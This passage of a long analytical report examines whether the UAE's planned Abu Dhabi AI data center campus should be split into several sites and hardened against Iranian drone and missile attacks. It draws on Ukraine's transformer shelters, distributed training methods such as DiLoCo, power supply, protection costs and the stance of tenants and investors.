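| Each hit stops one building | About 0.6 GW | About 0.6 GW |
| One hit stops the whole site | Almost 5 GW | About 3.5 GW |
| Three hits stop the whole site | About 4.7 GW | About 0.6 GW |

In the first row, every building has its own power, cooling and network connections, so six hits stop about six buildings, however far apart they are.

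In the second row, the buildings on a site depend on one another so heavily that a single hit stops them all. Each of the five smaller sites faces 20 drones. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.94²⁰, or about 71%, so on average Iran stops three or four of the five sites, and most of the computing with them.

In the third row, a site keeps running until the third hit. Each small site faces 20 drones, and the chance that three or more get through is about 11%, so most of the small sites survive. The single large site faces all 100 drones and is almost certainly hit at least three times.

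Iran could instead send all 100 drones at one of the small sites. The attack would very probably shut that site down, but the loss could not exceed 1 GW.

Dispersal therefore helps most when each site can withstand a hit or two, so it is a poor substitute for hardening. The first row also suggests an alternative that has received little attention in coverage of the revision. The UAE would get much of the same protection against drones by giving each group of buildings on the existing campus its own power, cooling and network links, although the buildings would still be next to the air base.

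The table overstates the benefit of dispersal in one respect, because it assumes that air defenses are equally good everywhere. Long-range systems such as Patriot protect a wide area, but the short-range weapons that shoot down many drones protect only their immediate surroundings. With five sites, the UAE would have to buy more of these short-range weapons or spread the ones it has more thinly.

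If thinner defenses let 12% of the drones through, the five sites would lose an average of about 1.2 GW in the first case, twice what one well-defended campus would lose. They would lose about 4.6 GW in the second case and 2.2 GW in the third. Dispersal would still be clearly better only in the third case.

A hit rate of 12% is quite possible. Russia launched up to 20 drones a day at one Ukrainian substation, and five or six hit on average, according to Serhiy Sukhomlyn, the head of Ukraine's infrastructure agency, quoted by 112.ua. That is a hit rate of at least 25%. Most of the drones were Shaheds, an Iranian-designed type that Iran also uses.

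### How many hits stop a site

The war has shown that a few hits can stop a large facility. In March, direct drone strikes disabled two AWS data centers in the UAE within a day. That month, Abu Dhabi's state oil company also shut down the country's largest refinery after a drone strike started a fire in the surrounding industrial complex. Missiles and drones damaged a large aluminum plant in Abu Dhabi, whose owner said restoring production could take a year.

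These facilities were not built to withstand attack, so they show what an attack does to an ordinary site. They resemble the second row of the table more than the third. The refinery is an especially useful comparison because its operator shut it down. A data center company might do the same after a single hit, to fight a fire or protect its staff, even if most of the servers still worked.

The measures that sources described to Reuters in September are meant to make a site tougher than that. They work against different weapons:

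| Measure | Drones | Falling debris | Ballistic missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptors | Stop most | Cause some of it | Stop nearly all, by the UAE's figures |
| Jamming | Diverts some | No effect | Little effect |
| Concrete shelters | Withstand many hits | Withstand it | May limit the damage |
| Underground rooms | Protect what is inside | Protect what is inside | Depends on depth and rock |
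| Backup power and cooling | Shorten the outage | Shorten the outage | Shorten the outage if they survive |

### Concrete shelters in Ukraine

Ukraine has tested concrete protection under fire more than any other country, mainly on its transformers. A transformer changes the voltage of electricity so that it can travel long distances or power equipment safely. Large ones take months to replace. Every large data center also needs transformers, so Ukraine's results apply directly to that part of an AI site.

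Ukraine has planned three levels of protection since 2023. Dunina (2026), in *Иллюзия защиты* ("The Illusion of Protection"), describes them for the Ukrainian magazine Focus:

- Level one consists of sandbags, containers and gabions, which are wire cages full of stones. They stop fragments from a nearby explosion.
- Level two is a reinforced concrete shelter around a transformer, which can withstand attack drones.
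- Level three is a massive structure that should survive a direct hit by a powerful missile.

Most of the evidence concerns level two. By October 2025, Ukraine had lost a total of one large transformer across the 74 facilities with this protection, after a direct hit by a heavy missile. Oleksandr Kharchenko, who directs a Ukrainian energy research center, called this 98% effectiveness, according to Media Center Ukraine's *Second-level power grid protection in Ukraine shows 98% effectiveness* (2025).

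That percentage is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 74 may include facilities that Russia never hit. Measuring how well shelters work would require counting the hits on them and how often the equipment inside survived. Individual cases are more informative. Kharchenko described a facility that kept working after its defenses took 13 hits in one attack. At the substation that faced up to 20 drones a day, the hits damaged an outer net, but the concrete held and protected the transformers from debris.

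Ukraine's energy minister, Denys Shmyhal, went further, saying that shelters had withstood up to 20 drone hits in some cases, and missile strikes as well, according to Ukrinform's *Second-level protection has proven its effectiveness at energy facilities*. He and Sukhomlyn are both responsible for protecting infrastructure, so neither is neutral, but they agree that concrete works well against drones.

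There is much less agreement about how well the shelters protect against ballistic missiles. In October 2026, Shmyhal said that 235 transformers had level-two shelters and that a ballistic missile had hit only one piece of protected equipment in six months (Shakhova, 2026, *Russia has damaged more than 800 Ukrainian energy assets since September*). One hit is too few to show how well the shelters work. Shmyhal has also said that engineers can repair protected facilities within a week of a ballistic strike, instead of taking months. But experts told Dunina that level-two shelters do not protect equipment from ballistic missiles.

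Both claims could be true. A missile may destroy the transformer it hits while the concrete walls protect the ones next to it. Repairs would then go much faster, even though the shelter failed to stop the missile.

Shelters have not prevented power outages in Ukraine. Russia damaged more than 800 pieces of energy equipment in September and October 2026, Shakhova reports. By mid-November, Shmyhal had counted more than 1,000 strikes since September, mostly on high-voltage substations, according to 24 Kanal's *Понад 1 тисяча ударів з вересня*. The published figures don't separate protected from unprotected equipment, so they don't prove that the shelters failed, but they do show that an attacker who strikes repeatedly can find many targets outside them.

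Power plants have fared worst. Culverwell (2026) reports in *Russia hits substation critical for nuclear power plant in biggest mass attack* that a Russian attack on November 3 with 289 drones, 59 cruise missiles and 17 ballistic missiles stopped three thermal plants belonging to the energy company DTEK. Dunina notes that Russia damaged about ten large thermal plants in the winter of 2022–23 and hit them again in later years.

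An AI data center is more like those plants than like a transformer, because its halls are large and much of its cooling equipment needs open air. Builders can put the transformers in concrete shelters and strengthen the roofs and walls, but they cannot enclose a 500 MW site the way Ukraine encloses a transformer. The good results for shelters are therefore better evidence for protecting a site's power supply than for the possibility of a drone-proof data center.

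### Why concrete may suit the UAE

The UAE has better air defenses against ballistic missiles than Ukraine. *Russia turns to new tactics to destroy Ukraine's energy grid this winter* (Culverwell, 2026) reports that Ukraine is short of air defenses and that the substations connecting Kyiv to other power sources are protected against drones but not ballistic missiles. Iran fired 137 ballistic missiles at the UAE on the first day of the war, eight times as many as Russia fired on November 3, and by the ministry's account none of them struck the country.

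Concrete is best at stopping drones, the weapons that the UAE's air defenses most often miss. The UAE reported that 90 drones and two ballistic missiles had come down on its territory by March 10. The International Energy Agency (IEA) found that Ukraine's concrete structures and nets had repelled some attacks when combined with air defense, as they would be in the UAE.

This advantage could shrink in a longer war. Interceptors can run out, and then more ballistic missiles would get through. Attackers also adapt to shelters. Sukhomlyn said that Russian drones used to carry 40 to 50 kilograms of explosives and can now carry up to 90. Russia has added jet-powered drones, which are faster and harder to shoot down. Iran reportedly used cruise missiles in Bahrain in July. Buildings that the UAE designs to withstand the drones of March 2026 may face heavier weapons by the time they open.

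### Building underground

Officials in Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia region expect this kind of escalation. Ivan Fedorov, who heads the region's administration, said that surface shelters can protect against Shahed drones, but that Russia will turn to heavier weapons once it sees that Shaheds don't work. The region is therefore moving two substations underground, according to Radio Svoboda's *Ключові для Запоріжжя підстанції будуть сховані під землею*.

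Ukraine's national grid operator, Ukrenergo, finished its first underground substation this year and is building a second (Aris, 2026, *Ukraine starts burying power substations ahead of a fourth winter of strikes*). Ukrenergo's chief executive, Vitaliy Zaichenko, said that moving substations underground would take years. Aris mentions no attack on the finished substation, so Ukraine has yet to provide evidence of how well the approach works.

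In November, il Giornale's *Strutture sotterranee, l'idea degli Emirati per proteggere la propria economia* (2026) described an Emirati idea to build everything from AI data centers to kerosene depots underground. Independent engineers have apparently not published an assessment of an underground AI data center as large as the UAE would need.

Heat is the obvious difficulty with building underground. Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center turns into heat, so a 500 MW site gives off as much as 250,000 two-kilowatt household heaters. The operator has to release that heat at the surface continuously. Even if every chip were under a mountain, a very large amount of cooling equipment would stay above ground, and the site would have to shut down if it lost too much of it.

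Rock would therefore protect the chips and data better than it would protect the service. That protection would still be valuable, because computing equipment such as chips is expensive and a company that loses only its cooling units can restart once it replaces them.

The mountain sites that the UAE is considering for sensitive data fit these limits well because they would need far less power than a site for training AI models. A site that uses a few megawatts gives off so little heat that its operator could install several separate cooling systems and shelter the parts on the surface.

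### Jamming and spare equipment

Jamming is the hardest measure to judge because the ministry's figures do not separate drones destroyed by missiles or guns from those diverted by jammers. A diverted drone that misses its target by several hundred meters may land harmlessly in empty desert, but in a city it may hit another building. In this respect, an isolated site is easier to defend than one in an industrial district.

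Jamming may also become less effective. Culverwell reports that Russia now uses large numbers of AI-powered attack drones. A drone that recognizes its target with a camera does not need a satellite signal or a radio link for the last part of its flight. It is unclear how many such drones Iran has, but Iran supplied Russia with its first Shaheds, and the two countries could share improvements.

Spare equipment is more certain to be useful than interceptors because it helps after any kind of damage. It has to be far enough from the main equipment that one hit does not stop both. It also has to remain usable during an emergency, unlike the AWS generators that the fire department shut off on March 1.

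Supplies from outside can matter just as much. Russia has attacked the railways that bring coal to Ukrainian power plants, Culverwell reports. If several of the UAE's new sites relied on the same gas pipeline or power lines, damage to that pipeline or those lines could stop them all.

### How long a location stays secret

The UAE may hope that Iran will not find the new sites, but the first one did not stay secret for long. The IRGC showed it in its April video.

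Large sites are hard to hide because their construction is visible from space, as Epoch AI's tracking of the Abu Dhabi campus shows. A 500 MW site would have about five 100 MW buildings, a large substation and power lines, and would take well over a year to build. Thousands of workers and many suppliers would also know where it is.

Underground construction hides the shape of the rooms, but not the trucks that remove the rock or the heat from the cooling equipment, which infrared cameras can detect. A small facility has a better chance of going unnoticed, because a data center of a few megawatts can look like a warehouse or an office building from above. An attacker would have to learn what was inside some other way.

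Governments and companies can also conceal the results of an attack. For security reasons, DTEK did not name the three power plants that stopped on November 3, and the Emirati arrests over footage may serve the same purpose. An attacker who does not know what he hit may waste weapons on a building already out of service, or leave a working one alone. But satellite images limit this secrecy too, as the IRGC's pictures of the damage in Bahrain showed.

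For the 4 GW that may move, secrecy is therefore most useful while a site is under construction and holds few chips. Keeping even some of the sites secret for longer would be more valuable. If Iran had found only three of five 1 GW sites, it could not deliberately attack the other two, however many of its drones got through.

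## What splitting the campus costs in computing, power and money

Dispersal would help the UAE only if Iran attacks, but the UAE would bear the costs regardless. Splitting the campus would reduce its computing capability only slightly. The UAE would have to spend more on power lines, spare equipment and protection, and few of those costs have been published.

### Why companies build very large sites

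The power capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Companies build sites this large mainly for training, because chips exchange data fastest over short cables within one site.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* lists several other drawbacks of training across multiple sites. A long link between sites can fail and interrupt the training, and engineers need more complicated software to coordinate the sites. The company also has to find land, permits and skilled workers for each site. Finally, nobody knows which training methods will come next. A single campus can run any method designed for scattered sites, as well as methods that need constant communication, which scattered sites may not be able to run.

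Electricity is the main reason to split a data center project. John Ketchum, the chief executive of the American utility NextEra, said that some locations could readily support 1 GW, but that 5 GW would "take some work". Epoch AI expects companies to build single sites of up to about 1 GW and to divide projects of more than 10 GW among several locations. The 5 GW Abu Dhabi campus falls between those sizes, so the UAE might have had reason to consider several sites even without a war.

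### Serving users from several sites

Splitting the campus does little harm to inference. TrendForce estimates that each of the 72-chip servers the partners chose for the first phase uses 140 kilowatts, so a 500-megawatt site would hold about 3,500 of them. Even a very large model needs only a few servers per copy, so each site could run many complete copies and answer users without help from the other sites.

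The added delay is also small. A cable from Abu Dhabi to the mountains in the northeast would be roughly 250 km long. At 5 microseconds per kilometer of fiber, moving a data center there would add at most 2.5 milliseconds to a round trip. A signal from Mumbai already takes at least 20 milliseconds to go to the Gulf and back, and AI services often take seconds to start an answer.

The US Department of Commerce promised "latency-friendly services" for people up to 3,200 km from the campus. A signal takes 16 milliseconds to cover that distance, so an extra 1.25 milliseconds would make little difference to the users farthest away, and closer users wouldn't notice it.

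Some training work is also easy to divide among sites. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. Making these attempts is a form of inference, so each site can work on its own tasks and send only the results. Epoch AI expects these attempts and the generation of artificial training data to use much of the computing in very large training runs.

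### Training one model at several sites

The hardest work to divide is pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. The simplest way to spread it over several sites is data parallelism:

1. Every site holds a complete copy of the model.
2. Each site processes a different part of the next batch of text and calculates how to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior.
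3. The sites send one another these updates and average them.
4. Every site applies the same average, so the copies stay identical, and the next batch begins.

When two sites train a model together, the capacity of the link between them is far more important than its length. Suppose the model has 1 trillion parameters and each update takes 2 bytes per parameter, or 2 terabytes (16 terabits) in total. A link that carries 100 terabits per second needs 0.16 seconds to send that much. If the sites are 250 km apart, the distance adds 0.00125 seconds each way.

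If each batch takes 5 seconds to process, the exchange would slow training by about 3%. The slowdown could be smaller because a site can start sending the first updates while it calculates the rest. With eight sites in a ring, each would send 1.75 times as much data, and the exchange would take about 0.3 seconds, or 6% of the processing time. But over a business internet connection of 10 gigabits per second, even two sites would need 27 minutes for every exchange, making training impractically slow.

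A fast link between sites costs little compared with an AI data center. At the American prices that Epoch AI uses, laying fiber underground costs about $53,000 per kilometer, and one pair of fibers can carry 51 terabits per second. A 250 km link with two pairs would therefore provide the required 100 terabits per second and cost about $13 million to lay, less than 0.05% of the first phase's $30 billion. The UAE would probably want a second cable on a different route, since an attacker could otherwise stop the joint training by cutting one cable, though each site could still serve users.

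Epoch AI analyzed a much more ambitious case, a 10 GW training run split among 23 sites in the eastern United States. A 4,800 km fiber ring with sixty times the capacity of the link in the example above would connect the sites. They would train a model with 72 trillion parameters, and each exchange between them would take about 0.22 seconds. Training would take at most 5% longer than at a single site, and the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of the buildings. Nobody has built such a network, but one within the UAE would be far shorter and would connect half as much computing.

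### Training across data centers in practice

Companies already train AI models across several buildings. Google did so for Gemini 2.5, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia tested data parallelism with a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centers 1,000 km apart, and it has also added functions to its training software for runs across distant sites.

Meta's more detailed account, *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026), reports that the company trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 chips in one building, but used more than 100,000 chips in several buildings for Llama 4. Only 11% of the network traffic passed between buildings, and the chips stayed busy. This is good evidence that the method works at a large scale, but only for short distances. Nearly all messages between the buildings arrived within 85 microseconds, and light travels at most 17 km through fiber in that time.

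Meta's engineers expect to need sites more than 200 km apart because no single location can get enough power. To prepare, they connected groups of chips through spools holding up to 500 km of fiber and simulated larger systems. They found that the loss in computing performance depends heavily on how engineers divide the work.

In one pair of tests, Li and colleagues compared data parallelism with pipeline parallelism, in which each site holds different layers of the model and passes its results to the next. The chips had only a sixteenth of the link capacity they could have used. Data parallelism was 28% faster for a conventional model, but pipeline parallelism was 49% faster for a model with 128 "experts", only some of which are used for each word. A company that chose the slower arrangement could lose much more than the 3% in the example above.

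Distance can also slow training more than that example suggests, because the example assumed a single exchange for each batch. In one of Meta's simulations, the software made 62 exchanges per batch, and in each, 1,024 chips passed small pieces of data around a ring. Training slowed sharply when the engineers raised the delay between buildings to 1 millisecond, about the delay of 200 km of fiber, because a thousand such waits in a row add up to a full second. Engineers can avoid most of this delay by combining the updates within each site before sending them over the long link.

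Long links are also less reliable. Meta loses more than twenty times as many data packets between regions as within a building, and the sites have to resend lost packets. The UAE's sites would all be in one small country, so they might lose fewer.

### Exchanging updates less often

Each site can also train alone for a while and then exchange only the total change to the model. Google DeepMind developed this method, called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication". If the sites in the earlier example exchanged updates once every 24 batches, each would send its 2 terabytes every two minutes instead of every five seconds.

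In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues improved the method so that the sites no longer wait for one another. A central program combines updates from whichever sites are ready, and a failed site can catch up later. In a simulation with a 5-billion-parameter model and eight data centers, ordinary data parallelism needed links of 198 gigabits per second to keep the chips busy 95% of the time, while the new method needed 0.84 after compressing the updates.

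*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard et al., 2026) also describes training a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training ran about as fast as with all the chips in one place. Ordinary data parallelism was at least ten times slower over the same links, but Douillard and colleagues call this comparison "somewhat contrived" because a company planning a large run would reserve faster links.

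They measured only small losses in the quality of the models:

| Test | Ordinary training | Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|
| 5-billion-parameter model, text | 62.5% | 62.8% |
| 5-billion-parameter model, images | 49.3% | 47.2% |
| 9-billion-parameter model, text | 67.8% | 68.0% |
| 9-billion-parameter model, images | 56.2% | 55.3% |

The models did as well as ordinarily trained models on text and slightly worse on images. Compressing each number in the updates from 16 bits to 4 raised a smaller model's prediction error by 0.09%, but compressing it to 2 bits raised the error by 32%.

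These models are far smaller than the trillion-parameter model in the example, so the results may not hold for the largest training runs. *DiLoCoX* (2025) proposes a related method for models with more than 100 billion parameters. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) argues that methods of this kind reduce communication but combine updates less effectively. The copies diverge while the sites train separately, so averaging them may give a worse result than calculating each update jointly.

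The method also tolerates failures, which is an advantage for the UAE. Ordinary training stops when one part of the system fails, but DeepMind's test runs continued after the loss of entire groups of chips. DeepMind was studying ordinary hardware failures, but a missile strike on one site would affect the software in much the same way. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, a system of eight groups spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training that could adjust to failures.

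Decoupled DiLoCo would also suit sites that open years apart and hold different generations of chips. In a test with two types of chip, waiting for the slowest group wasted 16% of the computing time. The method wasted none, and the model it trained scored about as well.

The UAE may not need any of these methods, because the first gigawatt would stay in one place. Epoch AI calculates that in 100 days, 10 GW of 2025-era chips could complete a training run a hundred times as large as the one for xAI's Grok 4, the largest known at the time. At the same ratio, 1 GW could complete a run ten times as large as Grok 4's, and 500 MW could complete one five times as large. Splitting up the campus therefore mostly affects companies that want to use more than a gigawatt to train a single model. American critics of the project already want to keep training on that scale out of the Gulf.

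### A quarter of the country's electricity

Splitting the campus would not reduce the electricity it needs, which Zanon estimates at up to a quarter of the UAE's current demand. The country uses roughly 150 terawatt-hours a year, an average of 17 GW, and a 5 GW campus running at 85% of its capacity would draw a quarter of that average.

Gas, solar and nuclear power would each play a different role in supplying the campus:

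- Gas plants can run day and night. Abu Dhabi's state energy companies TAQA and EWEC have arranged the financing for a 1 GW gas plant at Al Dhafra, partly to meet demand from AI, according to Sustainability ME News' *TAQA, EWEC Reach Financial Close on 1 GW Al Dhafra Power Plant*.
- Solar plants need batteries to supply a data center at night. Masdar, Abu Dhabi's renewable energy company, is building a plant with 5.2 GW of solar panels to deliver a constant 1 GW, as Rasheed (2025), in *World’s largest renewable energy project to create 10,000 jobs*, reports. Its batteries will hold 19 gigawatt-hours, enough to supply 1 GW for 19 hours.
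- Nuclear power also runs day and night. The UAE's only nuclear plant, at Barakah, has four reactors with a total capacity of about 5.6 GW, but they already supply other customers. If the campus takes some of their output, other plants will have to replace it.

The new gas and solar plants would together supply the AI project with at most about 2 GW. EWEC plans further projects, according to MEED's *Abu Dhabi moves ahead with AI power plants*. Industry sources told MEED that the solar project was meant to provide its constant gigawatt from April to October, when the days are longer. In winter, gas plants could make up the difference because the country needs less air conditioning.

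The solar and battery plant will cost about $6 billion, according to MEED's *AI accelerates UAE power generation projects sector*. It covers 90 square kilometers, more than three times the planned area of the AI campus, and should start operating by 2027, MEED reports in *Unlocking AI’s carbon conundrum*. Supplying the remaining 3 GW the same way would take about $18 billion and 270 square kilometers of land. The solar panels would have to stay above ground even if the UAE put its servers underground.

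Electricity is a fairly small part of the cost. MEED puts the price of power from the solar project at about $60 per megawatt-hour, and The Next Web gives $110 as a typical price for industrial customers in the Gulf before the war. A gigawatt of power for a full year would therefore cost between $530 million and $960 million, compared with $30 billion to build the first phase. A somewhat higher electricity price at a safer location would add little to the total.

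### Lines, substations and cooling for each site

Smaller sites are usually easier to connect to the grid. Epoch AI found that in the United States, requests to connect more than 200 MW take over 55 months to process, and that even the country's largest type of power line carries only 6 to 7 GW over long distances. A 5 GW campus would use most of that capacity, while a 500 MW site could connect wherever the grid has some spare capacity. The Emirati state owns most of its utilities and can probably approve connections much faster, but it still has to build the lines and substations.

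Part of that work is already under way. EWEC, TAQA and Masdar plan to invest about 36 billion dirhams ($9.8 billion) in Abu Dhabi power plants and grid infrastructure, including lines from the new plants to new sources of demand, according to Energy Connects' *TAQA and EWEC drive UAE's AI strategy and net zero goals*. They announced the plan when the campus was still a single site, so if the sites move, some of the new lines will have to go elsewhere.

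Sites outside Abu Dhabi would also involve other authorities, because each emirate largely carries out its own energy policy, as Chambers explains. Abu Dhabi and Dubai have established procedures for commissioning large power plants from private companies. The northern emirates, where the mountains are, have rarely used such procedures and leave more to their utilities. A small facility for military data would hardly strain their grids, but a 500 MW site might need new local power plants or a new power line from Abu Dhabi.

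Several sites also need more spare equipment than a single site does. If each large transformer can handle 500 MW, a single 4 GW campus would need eight, plus perhaps two shared spares. Eight separate sites would each need one transformer and at least one spare, or at least sixteen in total. The same applies to some of the switches, pumps and cooling units. This duplication helps make dispersed sites harder to knock out, so the UAE would lose some of that protection if it cut the extra equipment to save money.

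During training, chips alternate between calculating and exchanging data, so their power use can rise and fall sharply within fractions of a second. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported in August 2026 that these swings can strain batteries, generators and cooling systems as well as the grid. Nader Tahhan of ABB, which sells equipment to manage the swings, told the newspaper that engineers understand the problem and can solve it with batteries and fast digital switches. He also argued, reasonably, that this equipment is easier to include in a new data center than to add to an old one. Each of the UAE's new sites would need its own equipment. If several sites trained one model in step, their power use could also rise and fall at the same time.

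Cooling needs depend mostly on total power, but the location affects how a site can meet them. Evaporating water removes a lot of heat but uses about 1.5 cubic meters per megawatt-hour. A 500 MW site that relied on evaporation alone would use about 18,000 cubic meters a day, enough to fill seven Olympic swimming pools. The UAE gets most of its drinking water from desalination plants on the coast, so an inland site would need a long pipeline or large tanks. Fans and radiators use almost no water, but they take up more space and use more electricity, especially on hot afternoons.

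### The price of protection

Integrated Security Systems, a company that sells blast-proof and bulletproof panels, estimates that security features such as perimeter walls and protection for servers could add 5 to 7% to a data center's cost, according to The Washington Post. On the first phase's $30 billion, that would be $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion. This seems to be the only published estimate of what it costs to harden a data center in the Gulf.

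Whether this calculation is right depends on what the percentage applies to. Reuters gives $30 billion as the price of a "compute cluster" without breaking it down, but the figure almost certainly includes the chips. At the prices Epoch AI uses, the buildings for 1 GW cost about $9 billion and the servers about $15 billion, for a total of $24 billion. The servers in Abu Dhabi are a newer and probably more expensive type, so $30 billion is plausible for buildings and servers together, but it is more than three times the estimate for the buildings alone.

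If Integrated Security Systems' estimate of 5 to 7% refers to the building's cost, the company's features would add only about $450 million to $630 million per gigawatt. The company has a commercial interest in a low estimate, which makes its products look affordable.

| Cost for 1 GW | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Security features, share of the total cost | $1.5–2.1 billion | 5–7% of $30 billion |
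| Security features, share of the building cost | $450–630 million | 5–7% of $9 billion |
| War insurance | $150–300 million a year | Rates of 0.5–1% assumed in the Carnegie model |
| Two 250 km fiber routes | About $27 million | American construction prices |
| Underground construction | Unknown | No independent estimate published, apparently |
| Air defense | Unknown | No independent estimate published, apparently |

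The insurance figures are assumptions from a financial model, not quotes from insurers. If they are about right, five years of war insurance would cost $750 million to $1.5 billion, roughly as much as the security features. Insurers might charge less for a hardened site, which would offset part of the cost of hardening it.

Some measures under discussion, such as underground halls and interceptors, are far more ambitious than walls and panels. The Next Web expects hardening, anti-drone technology and higher insurance rates to make future Gulf data centers more expensive, but gives no figures.

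Chips cost the same wherever they are installed, so building underground raises only the cost of the building. If it doubled that cost, a gigawatt of capacity would cost roughly $39 billion instead of $30 billion, or 30% more, based on Epoch AI's prices. For a 10 MW facility in a mountain, doubling the building's cost would add only about $90 million. Cost is therefore another reason to put only the most sensitive data inside mountains.

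Whether protection is worth the money depends on the risk. Suppose an unprotected site has a 20% chance during its lifetime of an attack that destroys half its value. The expected loss is then 10% of the value. Protection that halved this loss would save 5%, about the low estimate for the cost of the security features. The estimated benefit would be larger if the UAE also counted income lost during repairs, or customers who would refuse to rent an unprotected building.

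The cost of dispersal is harder to estimate. Fiber is cheap, but the extra land, substations, spare equipment and guards are expensive, and construction prices vary by location. The cost of building a megawatt of computing capacity ranged from $9.3 million in San Antonio to $15 million in Reno among 19 American markets in a survey cited by Epoch AI. In the UAE, too, the choice of sites could affect the cost far more than the cables between them.

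The project's budget may never include air defense, because the UAE's armed forces already operate the systems that protect its cities and oil facilities and could extend them to the new sites. The Emirati state would then pay for the interceptors, and the companies that rent the computing would pay only for walls, concrete and spare equipment.

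## Will foreign companies and investors stay?

The campus needs tenants to help pay for walls and spare equipment. Winston Ma, the New York University professor who warned of "high-tech real estate with empty servers", said the Gulf's largest projects needed long-term commitments from Western hyperscalers and clear alignment with American regulation. The United States made its export rules much more favorable to the UAE in July 2026, but the campus still lacks commitments that match its scale.

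Ma expected the hyperscalers to hedge across their global networks of data centers, but did not predict that they would leave, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Washington Post. Hedging could be nearly as bad for Abu Dhabi as leaving, because a campus of several gigawatts needs customers willing to put a lot of their computing in one country.

Leaving servers idle would be expensive. Epoch AI puts the cost of the first 200 MW at $7.6 billion, and at the prices it uses, servers make up about five-eighths of that, or $4.8 billion. If the chips stay useful for five years, each year without customers would waste almost $1 billion. An empty building loses value much more slowly, so a cautious owner would put up the building first and order the chips only after a tenant has signed.

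### Amazon and Microsoft

Iranian attacks have hurt Amazon more than any other technology company, but it is still expanding in Saudi Arabia. Around the start of September, it promised to provide up to 50 MW of capacity by 2028 in the country's first "AI Zone", which it is planning with Humain. Amazon did not commit to a minimum, and 50 MW is less than 1% of what Humain wants to build by 2034. Amazon would also have to find customers for the capacity.

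AWS was due to open an ordinary cloud region in Saudi Arabia in December 2026, according to iFynx's *هل أصبح Azure متاحاً في السعودية؟* (2026) ("Is Azure Available in Saudi Arabia?"), a status check by a software company with clients in the Gulf. AWS announced the region in March 2024, with a planned investment of more than $5.3 billion, so finishing it is a weaker sign of confidence than starting it now would be. Even so, AWS could easily have justified postponing the opening after losing data centers in two neighboring countries.

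On August 31, Microsoft (2026) announced that its first Saudi cloud region would open to customers in November. It apparently had not opened by November 28. iFynx found that the company's public list of regions, updated six days earlier, still showed it as "coming soon". Such pages often change only on opening day. Microsoft had originally promised only that the region would open in the fourth quarter, so a December opening would be a minor slip.

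The location may worry customers more than the date. The region is in Dammam, on the Gulf coast about 50 km from the Bahraini capital, so it is hardly safer than the data centers in Bahrain that Iran struck in July. Some Microsoft services can automatically copy data to a second, paired region, but Microsoft lists none for Dammam. After AWS's losses in Bahrain, customers will probably want a copy of their data farther away, and they will have to arrange it themselves.

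Microsoft's financial plans are larger but mostly not new. In September its president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that the company would invest more than $10 billion in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait by 2030, according to Arab News' *Microsoft plans to invest over $10bn in the Gulf* (2026). The total includes $7.9 billion that Microsoft had already promised the UAE in 2025, according to TMTPost's *微软计划2030年前向中东投资超100亿美元，加强AI基础设施建设*. That leaves a little over $2 billion, some of which may be for the Saudi region that Microsoft was already building. TradeArabia's *Microsoft commits over $10bn to Middle East AI, cloud expansion* (2026) reported that the total also covers operating costs. Microsoft spoke of "sustaining" its planned investments, according to Geo News' *Microsoft plans over $10bn Gulf investment with focus on resilience* (2026).

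Microsoft's past spending is better evidence. Semafor's *Microsoft expands in UAE with $15.2B in investment* (2025) reported that the company expected to have put more than $7.3 billion into the UAE between 2023 and the end of 2025, including its stake in G42. Smith also sits on G42's board. Capital Brief's *Microsoft commits to spend USD8b on cloud, chips, in UAE* reported that more than $5.5 billion of the $7.9 billion still to come is for cloud and AI infrastructure. That $5.5 billion would pay for about 180 MW at the price of the Abu Dhabi campus's first phase. Microsoft could still cut the plan, but it has more to lose in the UAE than a company that has only announced investments.

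### OpenAI

OpenAI is the most important company for the Abu Dhabi campus, because it was supposed to take the whole first gigawatt. In September it had still not signed a lease. Bloomberg reported that month that OpenAI had also pulled back from other foreign Stargate sites.

OpenAI paused its British project because of electricity prices, so its lack of a lease in Abu Dhabi may not be a response to the attacks. The company may have become wary of expensive commitments abroad in general, in which case neither concrete shelters nor a peace agreement would be enough to bring it to Abu Dhabi.

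OpenAI has not turned away from the UAE as a market, however. On November 2, its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Abu Dhabi's crown prince, who watched the signing of four agreements. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*, describes the main ones:

- Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, will work with OpenAI for five years to bring its models to Emirati government bodies, businesses and schools.
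- Mubadala will use AI to find investments and assess their risks.
- The Abu Dhabi government will use OpenAI's models to check permit and certificate applications against its rules, while officials make the final decisions. A pilot already covers food imports.

The state oil company ADNOC also signed a multi-year deal with OpenAI and G42, according to Stanciuc's *ADNOC signs deal with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI agents* (2026).

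These deals cover the sale and use of OpenAI's models, and none is known to require the company to rent part of the campus. The government pilot runs on chips in UAE data centers, through an inference service OpenAI already offers there, so OpenAI can serve at least some Emirati customers without the campus. Checking one emirate's permits might take a few hundred chips, while a gigawatt would power hundreds of thousands. Five years of sales to ministries, schools and oil engineers could create far more demand than the permit checks, but nobody has published an estimate.

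### The suppliers

Nvidia faces less risk than a tenant because a customer that has paid for its chips bears most of the loss if a missile destroys them or nobody rents them. Marc Domenech, who runs Nvidia's business with companies in the Middle East, said in May that the war had made people more aware of how important it was to have AI systems under national control. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but Essaid's *UAE doubles down on US tech and AI ambitions amid Iran war* reports that Nvidia agreed to supply the Emirati company Aleria in March, during the heaviest attacks.

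Four months before Reuters reported the revision of the campus, Aleria's chief executive, Eric Leandri, said his company had first thought of building one center but now had to distribute it, "especially for security reasons". Aleria is an affiliate of a company that Sheikh Tahnoun chairs. Its project is separate from the campus and probably much smaller, but Leandri's remark is a rare on-the-record statement that an Emirati AI builder has chosen to disperse a data center because of the war.

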